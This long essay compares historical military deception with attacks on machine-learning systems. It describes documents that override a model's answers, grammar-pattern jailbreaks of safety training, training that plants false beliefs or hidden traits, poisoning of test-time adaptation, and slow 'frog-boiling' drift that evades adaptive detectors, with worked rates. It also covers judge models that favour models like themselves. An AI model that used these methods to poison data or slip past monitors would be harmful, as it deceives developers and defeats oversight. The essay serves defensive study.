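In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six leading models of the time on more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug doses and Olympic records. Each question came with a text in which they had changed the correct answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models abandoned their own correct answers for the false ones in the text more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had been less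 confident in their own answer.

No German staff officer stopped expecting a landing at Calais after reading one document. But a model that drops a belief because one document contradicts it isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Developers attach documents to questions because a model's training goes out of date, and they want the model to prefer the newer information. Deferring to the documents is a good policy if nearly all of them are honest, but it becomes a weakness when an adversary can write one of them.

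*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that language models were very willing to accept coherent passages that contradicted what they had learned. When given supporting and contradictory passages together, however, the models strongly favoured the side that agreed with their training. The second test is more like a real intelligence file, which usually contains evidence on both sides, and its result is closer to Magruder's principle. A false document that competes with true ones should therefore be more likely to deceive a model if it agrees with what the model has already learned.

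Errors about images can be much harder to correct. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models that accept both images and text to count what was there. The models averaged about 17 percent accuracy on the counting tasks, and most of their wrong answers were the number that would have been right for the familiar version. Telling the models to check their work or rely only on the image improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Heuer reports something similar in people, who still stuck too closely to their first estimates after experimenters had shown them the bias and urged them to resist it.

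A model's existing knowledge also affects which false beliefs further training can instil. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as fact. They tested whether the models used the claim in related problems, kept to it when challenged and represented it internally as they do real knowledge. The training often succeeded on all these tests, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle. The researchers chose all the planted documents themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same. It does suggest that false beliefs are more robust when they fit what a model has already learned.

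### Shortcuts that an adversary can satisfy

A model can also learn to rely on some clues more than others. Training rewards any feature that predicts the right label, even if it has little to do with the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer matched one of the two, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, while a widely used image-recognition model chose it about 22 percent of the time.

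Anyone could get that model to classify an object as an elephant by giving it the texture of elephant skin, without changing its shape. This weakness has shrunk. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape preference of 87 percent in a far larger model. But each new model may have learned other shortcuts that nobody has looked for yet.

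In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that language models learn to associate certain grammatical patterns with certain topics, and can use these associations as shortcuts. A model could answer "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammar as one about where Paris is. The researchers also used such patterns to bypass the safety training of two models, including GPT-4o, and get them to answer requests they should have refused.

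In a sense these attacks follow Magruder's principle, because the attacker gives the model inputs that fit patterns it has already learned. A German planner could have explained why he expected the landing at Calais, and an Allied planner could have guessed his reasons from a map. But a model's shortcuts may make no sense to anyone, so an attacker usually has to find them by experiment.

### Strong beliefs or missing ones

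Human targets were easiest to fool when the deception matched a strong belief, while the models in *ClashEval* were easiest to mislead when they were unsure. This apparent difference between people and models comes partly from comparing different tasks. Fortitude confirmed what the Germans already thought, whereas the false documents in *ClashEval* contradicted what the models had learned. Bayes' rule predicts both results, since the stronger a belief is, the easier it is to maintain and the harder it is to change.

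The remaining difference is one of degree, and it is large. A single text often overturned a correct answer, although the models tended to resist more when they were confident. For systems that read documents, the evidence therefore suggests that missing knowledge is the greater weakness. Magruder's principle still applies when a model must choose between conflicting documents, and it applies more strongly when a model looks at something familiar. But an attacker who can supply the only relevant document may not need to exploit what the model already believes.

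This matters in war because commanders often ask about things no model could have learned in training. A model's training data may describe an armoured division's usual equipment in detail, but it can't include where the division was this morning. If one report gives the location, the model has little to weigh against it. Rundstedt, by contrast, already had a view about Calais that a forged report would have had to overcome.

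Models also differ from people in how they get rid of a false impression. Heuer suggested that analysts might set aside their earlier judgements and rethink a problem from scratch, but knew of no experiment showing that people could do it. If a model's parameters stay fixed, an operator can delete a discredited report and run the question again, and the report won't influence the new answer. This works only if the operator finds every copy. An agent that has already summarised the report in its notes may keep the false conclusion after the report is deleted, and the report's influence is harder to remove from a model that has trained on it.

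## Habituation and false alarms

Fortitude exploited a belief the Germans already held. In other surprise attacks, the target formed its mistaken expectation from the events leading up to the attack. Conditioning means accustoming a target to a pattern, by repetition or in small steps, so that the real event looks normal. A deceiver may build the pattern on purpose, but it can also arise by chance, as when an army calls up its reserves several times for wars that don't happen. According to the US Army's manual, conditioning works because people often fail to notice small changes, even when these add up to a large one.

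We can separate conditioning from the use of an existing belief by asking what the target would have expected before the pattern began. German generals would have expected the invasion at Calais even without Allied deception. British radar operators had no reason to think heavy interference was normal until the Germans made it routine.

### Warships, bombers and an exercise

In February 1942 three large German warships left Brest, on the French Atlantic coast, and sailed home through the English Channel. The Germans could jam the British coastal radar, but a sudden burst of jamming would have raised the alarm. Byford's *‘Executive Fuller!’* reports that General Martini, the Luftwaffe's head of communications, therefore gradually increased the length and strength of the jamming over two weeks. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR*, however, gives three days for the build-up,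 while *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of a British naval history, describes intermittent jamming over some weeks.

On the morning of the breakout, the jamming began at about 9.20, and the British attached no importance to it until it became continuous an hour later. At 27 knots, the ships covered about 50 kilometres in that hour. But they had been at sea since the previous evening, and the British missed them during the night for reasons unrelated to conditioning. Radar faults had sent patrol aircraft home, in one case without a replacement, and the planners expected the Germans to pass Dover in darkness. Two Spitfires flew over the ships at 10.42, but their pilots reported nothing until they had landed. One new radar at Dover held a solid plot despite the jamming, according to the RAF, but the British first took the ships for air-sea rescue aircraft.

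Some watch officers did find the interference suspicious, but Byford reports that others called them "scaremongers". The jamming hadn't dulled everyone's perception, so the failure was partly social.

In the raid on Peenemünde, the German rocket research site on the Baltic, the British used a pattern meant to provoke a reaction. According to the US Army's manual, they routinely sent Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, along the same route to Berlin, where German fighters went up to meet them. On the night of 17 August 1943, eight Mosquitoes drew 203 fighters to Berlin while 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of the 597, or about 7 percent, mostly in the last wave. The Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* notes that the diversion protected the first two waves but not the last.

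It is hard to say how much the earlier raids contributed, because the Germans might have sent their fighters to Berlin anyway to defend the capital. The pattern was also less consistent than the story implies. *Minor Operations* records that seven Mosquitoes went to Berlin earlier that August, on a night when 656 heavy bombers attacked Milan and Turin. A careful German controller could have learned that Mosquitoes over Berlin didn't necessarily mean a large raid was following them. By the autumn such diversions rarely fooled the Germans, which is a risk of any repeated trick.

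Israel's surprise in October 1973 involved both conditioning and an older belief, which the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, called "the conception". According to it, Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. As Shalom (2024) summarises the usual account, Israel assumed that Egypt's leaders knew they would lose a war and so would not start one.

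The conditioning came from false alarms and exercises. Israel had mobilised its reserves a few times for wars that didn't happen, according to The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies*. In May 1973 the government called up some reservists at great cost, although Military Intelligence thought war very unlikely, and no war came. That autumn Egypt held its annual manoeuvres, announced well in advance. Units moved up to the Suez Canal to train and then withdrew, but left some troops hidden there.

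The Agranat Commission found that the intelligence staff had received numerous warnings. The staff explained the deployment as an exercise like earlier ones, although its size was unprecedented. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as low. They gave a definite warning at about 4.30 the next morning, and the attack began at about 2 that afternoon.

Israel's leaders learned from the May alarm that mobilising was expensive and that Military Intelligence had been right to predict peace. That correct prediction was weaker evidence of skill than it seemed, because anyone who always predicted peace would also have been right in May.

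A few false alarms shouldn't have had much effect on a careful reasoner. Suppose a government has no idea how often build-ups on its border lead to war, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n build-ups without a war, it should estimate the chance that the next one leads to war as 1/(n + 2), which is 20 percent after three. If being caught unprepared would be 20 times as bad as mobilising, the government should mobilise whenever the chance is above 5 percent, and the chance would fall below that only after more than 18 false alarms. If the government starts out thinking war unlikely, its estimate will fall below 5 percent much sooner. In 1973 the conception probably contributed more to the failure than the false alarms did, and the Agranat Commission put it first among its reasons for the failure.

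### Counting the false alerts

*Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA research paper, found that surprise occurred in 24 of 26 engagements that followed false alerts (92 percent) and in 132 of 198 that did not (67 percent). Deceivers had rarely planned the false alerts, so the figures are poor evidence of how well deliberate false alarms work.

The US Army's manual repeats the percentages but describes the second group as deceptions without false alerts. This can't be right. The group contains 198 engagements, while Whaley's enlarged collection, whose totals the CIA's figures nearly match, has only 131 with deception. The manual also mentions 23 cases that combined false alerts with deception, all of which achieved surprise. Together with Whaley's totals, this is enough for a rough reconstruction:

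| Surprise achieved | False alerts | No false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | about 100 of 108 (93%) |
| Without deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | about 32 of 90 (36%) |
| All engagements | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

(The CIA's total is eight engagements short of Whaley's, and the reconstruction assumes that these eight involved no deception.)

Surprise was more common when there had been false alerts, by about 26 percentage points across all engagements but only about 7 among those with deception. Most of the apparent effect arises because false alerts usually occurred alongside deception, which nearly always went with surprise anyway. The remaining difference could be chance. If false alerts made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that all eight failed deceptions fell outside the 23 deception cases with false alerts. False alerts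 may still help an attacker, but the evidence for this comes more from individual cases than from the count.

### Detectors that relearn what is normal

An opponent can condition a program only if earlier inputs change how it handles later ones. A classifier with fixed parameters that processes each image separately will handle the thousandth decoy the same way as the first. But many attack-detection programs keep updating their model of normal activity, because normal activity changes.

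A program that monitors radio noise at a radar station might raise an alert when a reading is more than 20 percent above the average of the previous seven days. Suppose an opponent starts raising a steady noise level by 3 percent a day. After a week, the previous seven readings are the current reading divided by 1.03, 1.03² and so on up to 1.03⁷, so their average is about 89 percent of the current reading. Each day's reading is then about 12 percent above the average (1/0.89 ≈ 1.12), which is too little to trigger an alert. After 30 days the program still hasn't raised one, although the noise is 1.03³⁰ ≈ 2.4 times its original level, an increase that would have triggered an alert if it had happened overnight.

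An opponent who knew the rule could raise the noise by 4.7 percent a day without triggering an alert, almost quadrupling it in 30 days. A rule that compared each reading with the original level would catch the 3 percent daily growth on the seventh day. So would a rule that compared each reading with the average of all past readings, if it started with a month of genuine readings.

Computer scientists call this kind of attack frog-boiling, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes an early version, in which an attacker disrupts a computer network while always staying under the threshold at which the network would reject its messages. A later study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), tested slow poisoning on neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and that operators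 periodically retrain. The researchers repeatedly added poisoned readings to the existing training data and retrained the detector. They found such detectors fairly hard to poison. The older readings probably helped, for the same reason that a month of honest readings helps in the radio example.

Many intrusion detectors keep a store of past examples, called a replay buffer, so that training on new traffic doesn't erase what they learned earlier. This protects a detector only while the stored examples are clean. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corruption in the buffer carries forward into later updates.

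More recent attacks target test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its parameters to unlabelled inputs during use. This helps the model cope with new conditions, but it relies on nobody having tampered with the incoming data. One attack reviewed in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) needs only a small fraction of malicious examples in a batch to hijack the adaptation. A stealthier attack, in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), is designed to make the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, while it behaves almost normally on everything else. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker needs no access to the original training data.

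These attacks work because the system learns from data that an opponent can influence. They do not depend on boredom, fear of ridicule or the cost of calling up reserves, so this part of the historical lesson seems to be structural.

### Alerts that people stop heeding

Even when a detector works, someone has to act on its alerts. Suppose one event in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million events, it will flag 99 hostile ones and 9,999 harmless ones. An operator who dismisses every alert will miss every attack, even though about 99 percent of those dismissals will be correct.

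The Channel breakout offers some evidence that operators respond in this way. Between 8.25 and 10.00 that morning, British radar showed German aircraft north of Le Havre, where they were protecting the ships. *Coastal Warfare* says such plots were common, so nobody realised what these meant. The radar had worked, but similar plots had often meant nothing. This is only one case, and it can't show how many false alarms it takes before people stop paying attention.

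An opponent can speed up habituation by deliberately setting off alerts. If developers retrain a detector on the alerts that operators dismissed, it could also learn to classify as normal whatever tired operators dismissed by mistake.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

One response is to stop the detector from relearning what is normal, so that its baseline can't drift. In the radio example, a fixed baseline catches the opponent within a week. But if ordinary noise grows by 1 percent a month, the same rule will start raising false alerts after 19 months and then raise one every day. The people who read these alerts may learn to ignore them.

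Real systems have this problem. Some detectors compare a computer's activity with its past behaviour, and *METANOIA* (2025) warns that a harmless change, such as a user switching work environments, can cause an unacceptable rate of false alarms. *Trident* (2026) explains that programs that recognise malicious software also get gradually worse after training, because attackers keep modifying their code. To keep up, experts usually label new samples periodically, and developers retrain the program on them. This is slower than automatic relearning, but it means an attacker has to fool the experts too.

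Another remedy is a separate program that detects when the data have changed, though it may not identify who caused the change. In attack detection, according to *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), the change is permanent and partly caused by adversaries. Adversaries can also attack the detector itself. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against these detectors. A defender therefore can't assume that tests of the classifier also cover the detector.

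A detector can also miss slow drift because of what it measures. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests several detectors that compare a model's prediction errors with a baseline recorded before the drift began. One measures how much the errors vary within a 50-step window. If an opponent slowly increases all the errors by a similar amount, the variance within each window will hardly change, so even a good baseline will not help this detector much.

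Other researchers let the baseline change under stricter conditions. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studies when a retrained detector should replace the current one, rather than assuming the newer one is better. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) presents a method that keeps a list of normal patterns and can add, suspend or revive them, so a recurring anomaly isn't automatically treated as normal. The method matched or outperformed existing ones on six real datasets. But it decides whether an unfamiliar pattern is a genuine change partly by how often the pattern occurs around the same time, and a patient opponent may be able to control that frequency.

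Much of this work deals with data that changes without an adversary's interference. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) warns that careless updates can erase a detector's knowledge of old attacks, but it explicitly leaves out drift that an adversary causes. Good results against ordinary drift are therefore only weak evidence that a detector is safe against a deceiver.

A defender can also use two baselines at once. In the radio example, the seven-day rule could keep adapting while a second rule compared each reading with the level a year earlier. Analysts exposed the disguised Soviet bunkers in a similar way, by comparing years of imagery. Ordinary growth of 1 percent a month comes to less than 13 percent a year, so it would not set off the second rule, but growth of 3 percent a day would set it off within a week. An opponent who knew both rules could still raise the noise by 1.5 percent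 a month undetected, but would need almost five years to reach the level that previously took 30 days.

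## Sources the adversary controls

An opponent can fool the detector at one listening station by slowly raising the radio noise there, but has to raise the noise at both stations if the target also listens from a second. The general rule is called Jones's Lemma, after R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. Extra channels therefore protect a target only if the deceiver doesn't control them all. Otherwise, they make the target more confident in something false.

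Fuchs and Khargonekar, in *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, turn the rule into a game. A drug dealer hides a stash in a warehouse or a community centre, and the police can raid only one of them. Informants tell the police where the drugs are, but the dealer can bribe any number of them at a fixed price each, and the police know this. If unbribed informants are always right, the dealer's best deception is to put the drugs in the warehouse and bribe every informant to name the community centre. This is worth doing only while

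number of informants × price of each ≤ G

where G is how much better off the dealer is if the police raid the community centre and find nothing than if they find the drugs there. If G is 10 and each bribe costs 2, the dealer can afford to corrupt five informants at most. With six, the dealer does better to bribe nobody and use the community centre, where the drugs would be harder to link to him.

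The police in this game never do worse than they would with no informants, because they allow for bribery and can always ignore what they hear. Real targets often fail to do this. In the game, the deceiver must also pay for every extra channel. In wartime Britain and the Netherlands, the target itself supplied new channels, and the deceiver took them over as they arrived.

### German spies in British hands

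MI5, the British security service, caught German agents as they reached Britain and had many of them report to Germany under its direction. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that the British thereby "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until the Allies returned to France. Masterman was an Oxford historian who chaired the Twenty Committee, which decided what the agents could tell the Germans. He wrote the account in 1945 with access to the files, and later wanted it published partly to restore confidence in the secret services, so he was well informed but not neutral. British control was also incomplete, since Jan Willem Ter Braak, a Dutchman spying for Germany, stayed at large for five months before he ran out of money and killed himself in March 1941.

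By Masterman's count, Germany had six main kinds of source on Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio, prisoners, pre-war knowledge checked against newspapers, neutral embassies, and agents. The British claimed to control only the agents. The other five limited what the agents could say, because an agent who contradicted an aerial photograph would lose the Germans' trust. But a photograph of landing craft doesn't show where they will go, or whether they are dummies. On questions like these, the Germans could check an agent's report against little except other agents' reports.

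The Germans could have checked one agent against another if the two were unconnected, but their own arrangements made this difficult. They often gave a new spy the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always already working for the British. They sent £100 to an agent called TATE through another called SNOW, so any doubt about SNOW should have extended to TATE. When they tried to send TATE money by courier from Hamburg, the British arrested one of the couriers and later executed him.

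The British didn't know how few independent sources the Germans had. In 1940 a German consul told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel and wait for a contact, which suggested that other spies were at work. For years MI5 assumed that unknown agents might be checking its stories, and Masterman later thought this had made it too cautious about lying. Germany got a little protection from agents who didn't exist, because MI5 couldn't rule them out.

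Some German questions did work as tests of identity. The Germans asked one agent about dividing his dead grandmother's estate, a question MI5 could not have answered without his help. He was cooperating with MI5, so he gave convincing answers. The Germans could tell from them that they were dealing with the right man, but not whether he was still on their side.

The British tried to expose one of their double agents, SCRUFFY, to make the others look genuine. He was a Belgian seaman who had arrived in September 1941 with good secret ink and an address in Lisbon to write to. MI5 had someone else impersonate him and filled his letters with crude mistakes, so that the Germans would think it ran double agents badly. The Germans never noticed, and MI5 gave up. Heuer attributes this to the Germans' existing beliefs. He may be right, but they could also have missed the mistakes because they didn't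 read the letters carefully.

Masterman's own explanation is mostly about how German military intelligence, the Abwehr, organised its work. Any officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige depended on that agent's reputation. So when Berlin doubted a report, the officer who knew the case best was also the agent's keenest defender. He might also pass reports up without examining them closely or even naming the source, so his superiors could not spot contradictions. Masterman saw a milder form of this attachment to agents among British case officers.

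False predictions did not expose the double agents. They repeatedly warned of an invasion of Norway that never came, and MI5 expected each warning to ruin the agent who sent it. The Germans usually decided that the Allies had dropped the plan, or that an honest agent had mistaken dummy landing craft for real ones. Both explanations were reasonable. An honest spy looking at the same harbour would have sent much the same report, so a false prediction was weak evidence of treachery. To tell an honest mistake from a deception, the Germans needed information about the agent's situation as well as about Norway.

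### Dutch agents in German hands

The British had that kind of information in the Netherlands and ignored it. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe, told its radio operators to put agreed errors, called security checks, in their messages. If the errors were missing, London was supposed to suspect that the Germans had caught the operator. The Germans captured Huub Lauwers in March 1942 and made him transmit as part of an operation they called *Englandspiel*, the England game. He left out his checks and even included letters that spelled "caught", but London went on sending agents and supplies.

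Accounts differ on what happened to the checks afterwards. According to the history blog heroespath, SOE in London asked Lauwers about his "true check", and Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr officer in charge, read the question and made him explain it. The blog says every later message sent under German control carried both checks. Other accounts say the captured operators kept leaving them out. If the blog is right, SOE noticed the fault but, by asking about it over a channel it had reason to doubt, enabled the Germans to correct it.

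The Germans used the captured radios to arrange parachute drops and waited at the landing sites. From the end of May 1942 until the drops stopped a year later, they seized nearly every new SOE agent on arrival. London gained more radio links but no independent information, because each new operator had landed at a place the Germans had helped to choose. The Germans captured 54 agents in all, and 50 of them died.

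SOE's rival service, MI6, had faced the same trick in the same country. MI6 broke off contact when a captured agent left out his security check, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. An earlier German attempt to use a captured MI6 transmitter had also failed. The two services had much the same safeguard, and it worked when the people in London acted on it.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, grew suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, although frightened operators working in hiding elsewhere made plenty. His superior asked for proof. *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* (Malcher, 2021) describes how Marks sent a message so garbled that only a trained codebreaker could read it. A genuine operator would have asked London to repeat it, but no such request came. Marks said this proved "beyond doubt" that the Germans held the agents. A single missing request could have had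 an innocent cause, such as a broken receiver, but SOE could have repeated the test with each operator in turn with very little effort.

Other evidence came from outside the radio links. The air force found that its aircraft reached the Dutch drop zones without trouble but came under fire on the way home, and it lost 12 in less than a year. Whenever London asked for an agent to return, some accident prevented it. Marks reported his suspicions to SOE's leaders in January 1943, but months passed before they acted. The air force stopped the flights after May because of its losses.

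The Dutch Section insisted that it had its own ways of checking on its agents. It also would have disliked admitting such a disaster to MI6, its rival. The Dutch economist van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call the failure "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He adds that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy was operating their radios, which makes the incompetence of a few Dutch Section officers a less convincing explanation.

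Two captured agents escaped in the autumn of 1943 and told Dutch diplomats in Switzerland what had happened. Giskes had already used a controlled radio to warn London that the two men had gone over to the Germans, and the British locked them up when they arrived. A deceiver with several apparently trustworthy sources can use them to discredit the honest one, and simply counting channels does not account for this danger.

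### Curveball, a fabricator without an enemy behind him

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on such weapons, concluded in its 2005 report that almost everything the United States thought it knew about the laboratories came from him, and that he had made it up. American intelligence issued almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001.

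A hundred reports from one man can look like a hundred pieces of evidence. The number of people behind the claim was also misleading. When Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four human sources. One was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged a fabricator in May 2002, but the agency had not withdrawn his reporting. Another recanted after the war. The sources who seemed to corroborate Curveball had said far less than he had, and much of the weight given to their reports came from his.

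The Americans could have tested Curveball by questioning him, but the Germans would not let them. One reason they gave was that he spoke no English. An American doctor who met him briefly in 2000 found that he spoke it very well, and suspected that he had a drinking problem. Each organisation could assume that another had checked whether he was truthful. The Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed his reports, but it saw itself as a conduit and did not try to establish whether they came from a truthful source.

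The Americans could also have given more weight to their satellite images, which showed a wall blocking the path that the trailers supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts explained the wall away, partly by suggesting that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. The images were an independent channel that gave the right answer, but the analysts reinterpreted them to fit the source they were meant to be checking.

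Curveball's case shows that a target can turn one unreliable source into an apparently well-supported conclusion without any help from an enemy. An enemy who noticed a target doing this would have to corrupt only the first source. The case can't show how a deceiver gains control of channels or adapts to a target's checks, because nobody has shown that a foreign government planted Curveball, and investigators found no sign that Iraqi exile groups had coached him.

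### Counting sources and counting origins

Suppose a deception fools each of three sources with probability 0.2. If the sources are independent, it fools all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent. Now add a 10 percent chance that one adversary controls all three, in which case all of them are certain to pass on the false story. The probability that all three mislead the target is then

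0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

or about 11 percent. Part of the increase comes from making each source less reliable on its own, but not much of it. If we reduce the other risks so that each source still misleads the target exactly 20 percent of the time overall, the three still fail together about 10 percent of the time.

Agreement among sources is also weaker evidence when one adversary could control them all. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the story when every source reports it. It assumes that uncontrolled sources are right 80 percent of the time, and that an adversary who controls the sources would push the story whether or not it was true.

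| Sources, all agreeing | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with 10% risk of one controller | Likelihood ratio, if independent | Likelihood ratio, with 10% risk of one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 64 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | about 1 million | 2.0 |

With a 10 percent risk of common control, three agreeing sources are only slightly stronger evidence than one independent source, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Ten honest sources that are each right 80 percent of the time would all be right only about 11 percent of the time, so when all ten agree, common control becomes a serious rival explanation. Marks reasoned the same way when he became suspicious of the Dutch messages because they had no errors.

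A careful deceiver can avoid unnatural agreement among its sources. The Twenty Committee kept its agents from contradicting each other on important facts, but also made sure their reports didn't look too much alike. Checking for unnatural agreement will catch clumsy controllers but not one as careful as the Committee, so the target needs to know where the reports came from.

### Copies in the training data

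An AI developer faces this problem on a far larger scale. Websites copy each other and news sites print the same agency reports, so a claim on a thousand pages may have a single author. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. It also found that almost 14 percent of the documents in a collection of news articles had near-duplicates, often because several sites had carried the same article. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another collection for training language models, were duplicates.

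Copies matter because ordinary training doesn't discount passages that share an origin. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models reproduced a sequence that occurred 10 times in their training data roughly 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The paper measured word-for-word reproduction, not acceptance of a claim, so the figure doesn't show how much more a model will rely on a statement that appears ten times in its training data.

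Developers now commonly remove duplicates before training. Lee and colleagues found that this made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. But the usual programs compare wording, so if ten sites each rewrite the same false report, all ten versions may survive. A network of sites that floods the web with propaganda can produce such rewrites with little effort. Curveball's reports would have passed such a filter, since each one contained something new.

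Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, creates a less visible kind of shared origin. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. Although the numbers contained no visible reference to owls, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training.

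The effect generally appeared only when the two models had started from the same or closely matched parameters, so it doesn't show that any model can pass any trait to any other. But developers often use one version of a model to produce training data for another. If an adversary has corrupted the first version, its successors may inherit the fault, much as each new SOE operator landed in a trap set with the help of an earlier radio. The experimenters put the preference in the first model themselves, and an outsider would find it harder to corrupt a developer's model.

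### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking a second model to check an answer is less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for this tendency. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

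Shared training data is one likely reason, though the comparison can't separate it from others. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make every well-informed model "wrong" in the same way. Programs can also fail on the same inputs without having any data in common. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification to write a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some cases were harder than others.

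Why several models fail on the same inputs matters less to a defender than the fact that they do, because an adversary can search for those inputs. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs may therefore understate the danger. If two models are each wrong about 5 percent of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.25 percent. An adversary who finds those images and shows the models nothing else will fool both every time.

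The same problem affects models that check other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. Such a judge resembles the Abwehr officer who defended his own agent, but its bias does not come from wanting to protect a career.

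Using different sensors does not guarantee independence either. Combining a camera with a radar is a common defence because they measure different things, but the programs that interpret those measurements may be trained on the same labels. Suppose a developer takes the labels for both programs from one target database, which lists a missile launcher as a crane. Both programs will learn to call the launcher a crane, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

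A person looking at the picture may be a better check than a second program. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared which images people and image-recognition networks got wrong. Different networks tended to fail on the same images, but the overlap between networks and people was little more than chance would produce. Later networks have moved closer to human judgement. The person also has to see the picture itself, because an officer who sees only that both programs labelled it "crane" has no evidence independent of theirs.

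## Data poisoning: planted evidence that a model learns

A database entry that lists a missile launcher as a crane may be a clerk's mistake, but it is data poisoning if an opponent arranged it. Once a developer has trained a model on the false entry, its effect is spread across the model's parameters, and nobody can simply remove it.

Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. The gradient is the direction of change that would increase the error fastest, so the training program moves the parameters the other way:

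new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient of the batch

This formula does not depend on who wrote an example or why, so a planted example changes the parameters in the same way as an honest one. The effect of the planted examples depends largely on what the model learns about the same subject from the honest ones.

### Degradation, false beliefs and backdoors

An attacker who adds random junk to the training data makes the model a little worse at everything. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its error on clean data is ½hθ², and the poison adds a constant gradient g that pulls θ away from zero. If the poison makes up a small share ε of the data, training settles at about θ = −εg/h, and the error on clean data rises by ε²g²/2h. Halving the share of poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

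Real language models don't follow this rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean and poisoned models and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poison share, with a non-integer exponent that changed with the model's size and during training. They prove that smooth problems like the one above can't normally produce such an exponent.

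Their explanation is that rare examples carry much of the information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples discards rare truths if the limit is tight and lets in more poison if it is loose. In one case of their simplified model, cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage 1,000-fold if data are very plentiful, but only 22-fold if the data just keep pace with the number of things to learn. The smooth rule would predict a 10,000-fold reduction. They offer this as a hypothesis about language models. Whether or not it is right, general degradation is a poor way to attack a model, because it lowers scores on ordinary tests, which a developer can notice.

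A more ambitious attacker might plant a false belief, for example that one vaccine has fewer side effects than another. Honest pages on the subject compete with the planted ones. If 250 pages make the false claim and 250 contradict it, the attacker has written half of the training pages on the question, but if 100,000 pages contradict it, the attacker's share falls to about 0.25 percent.

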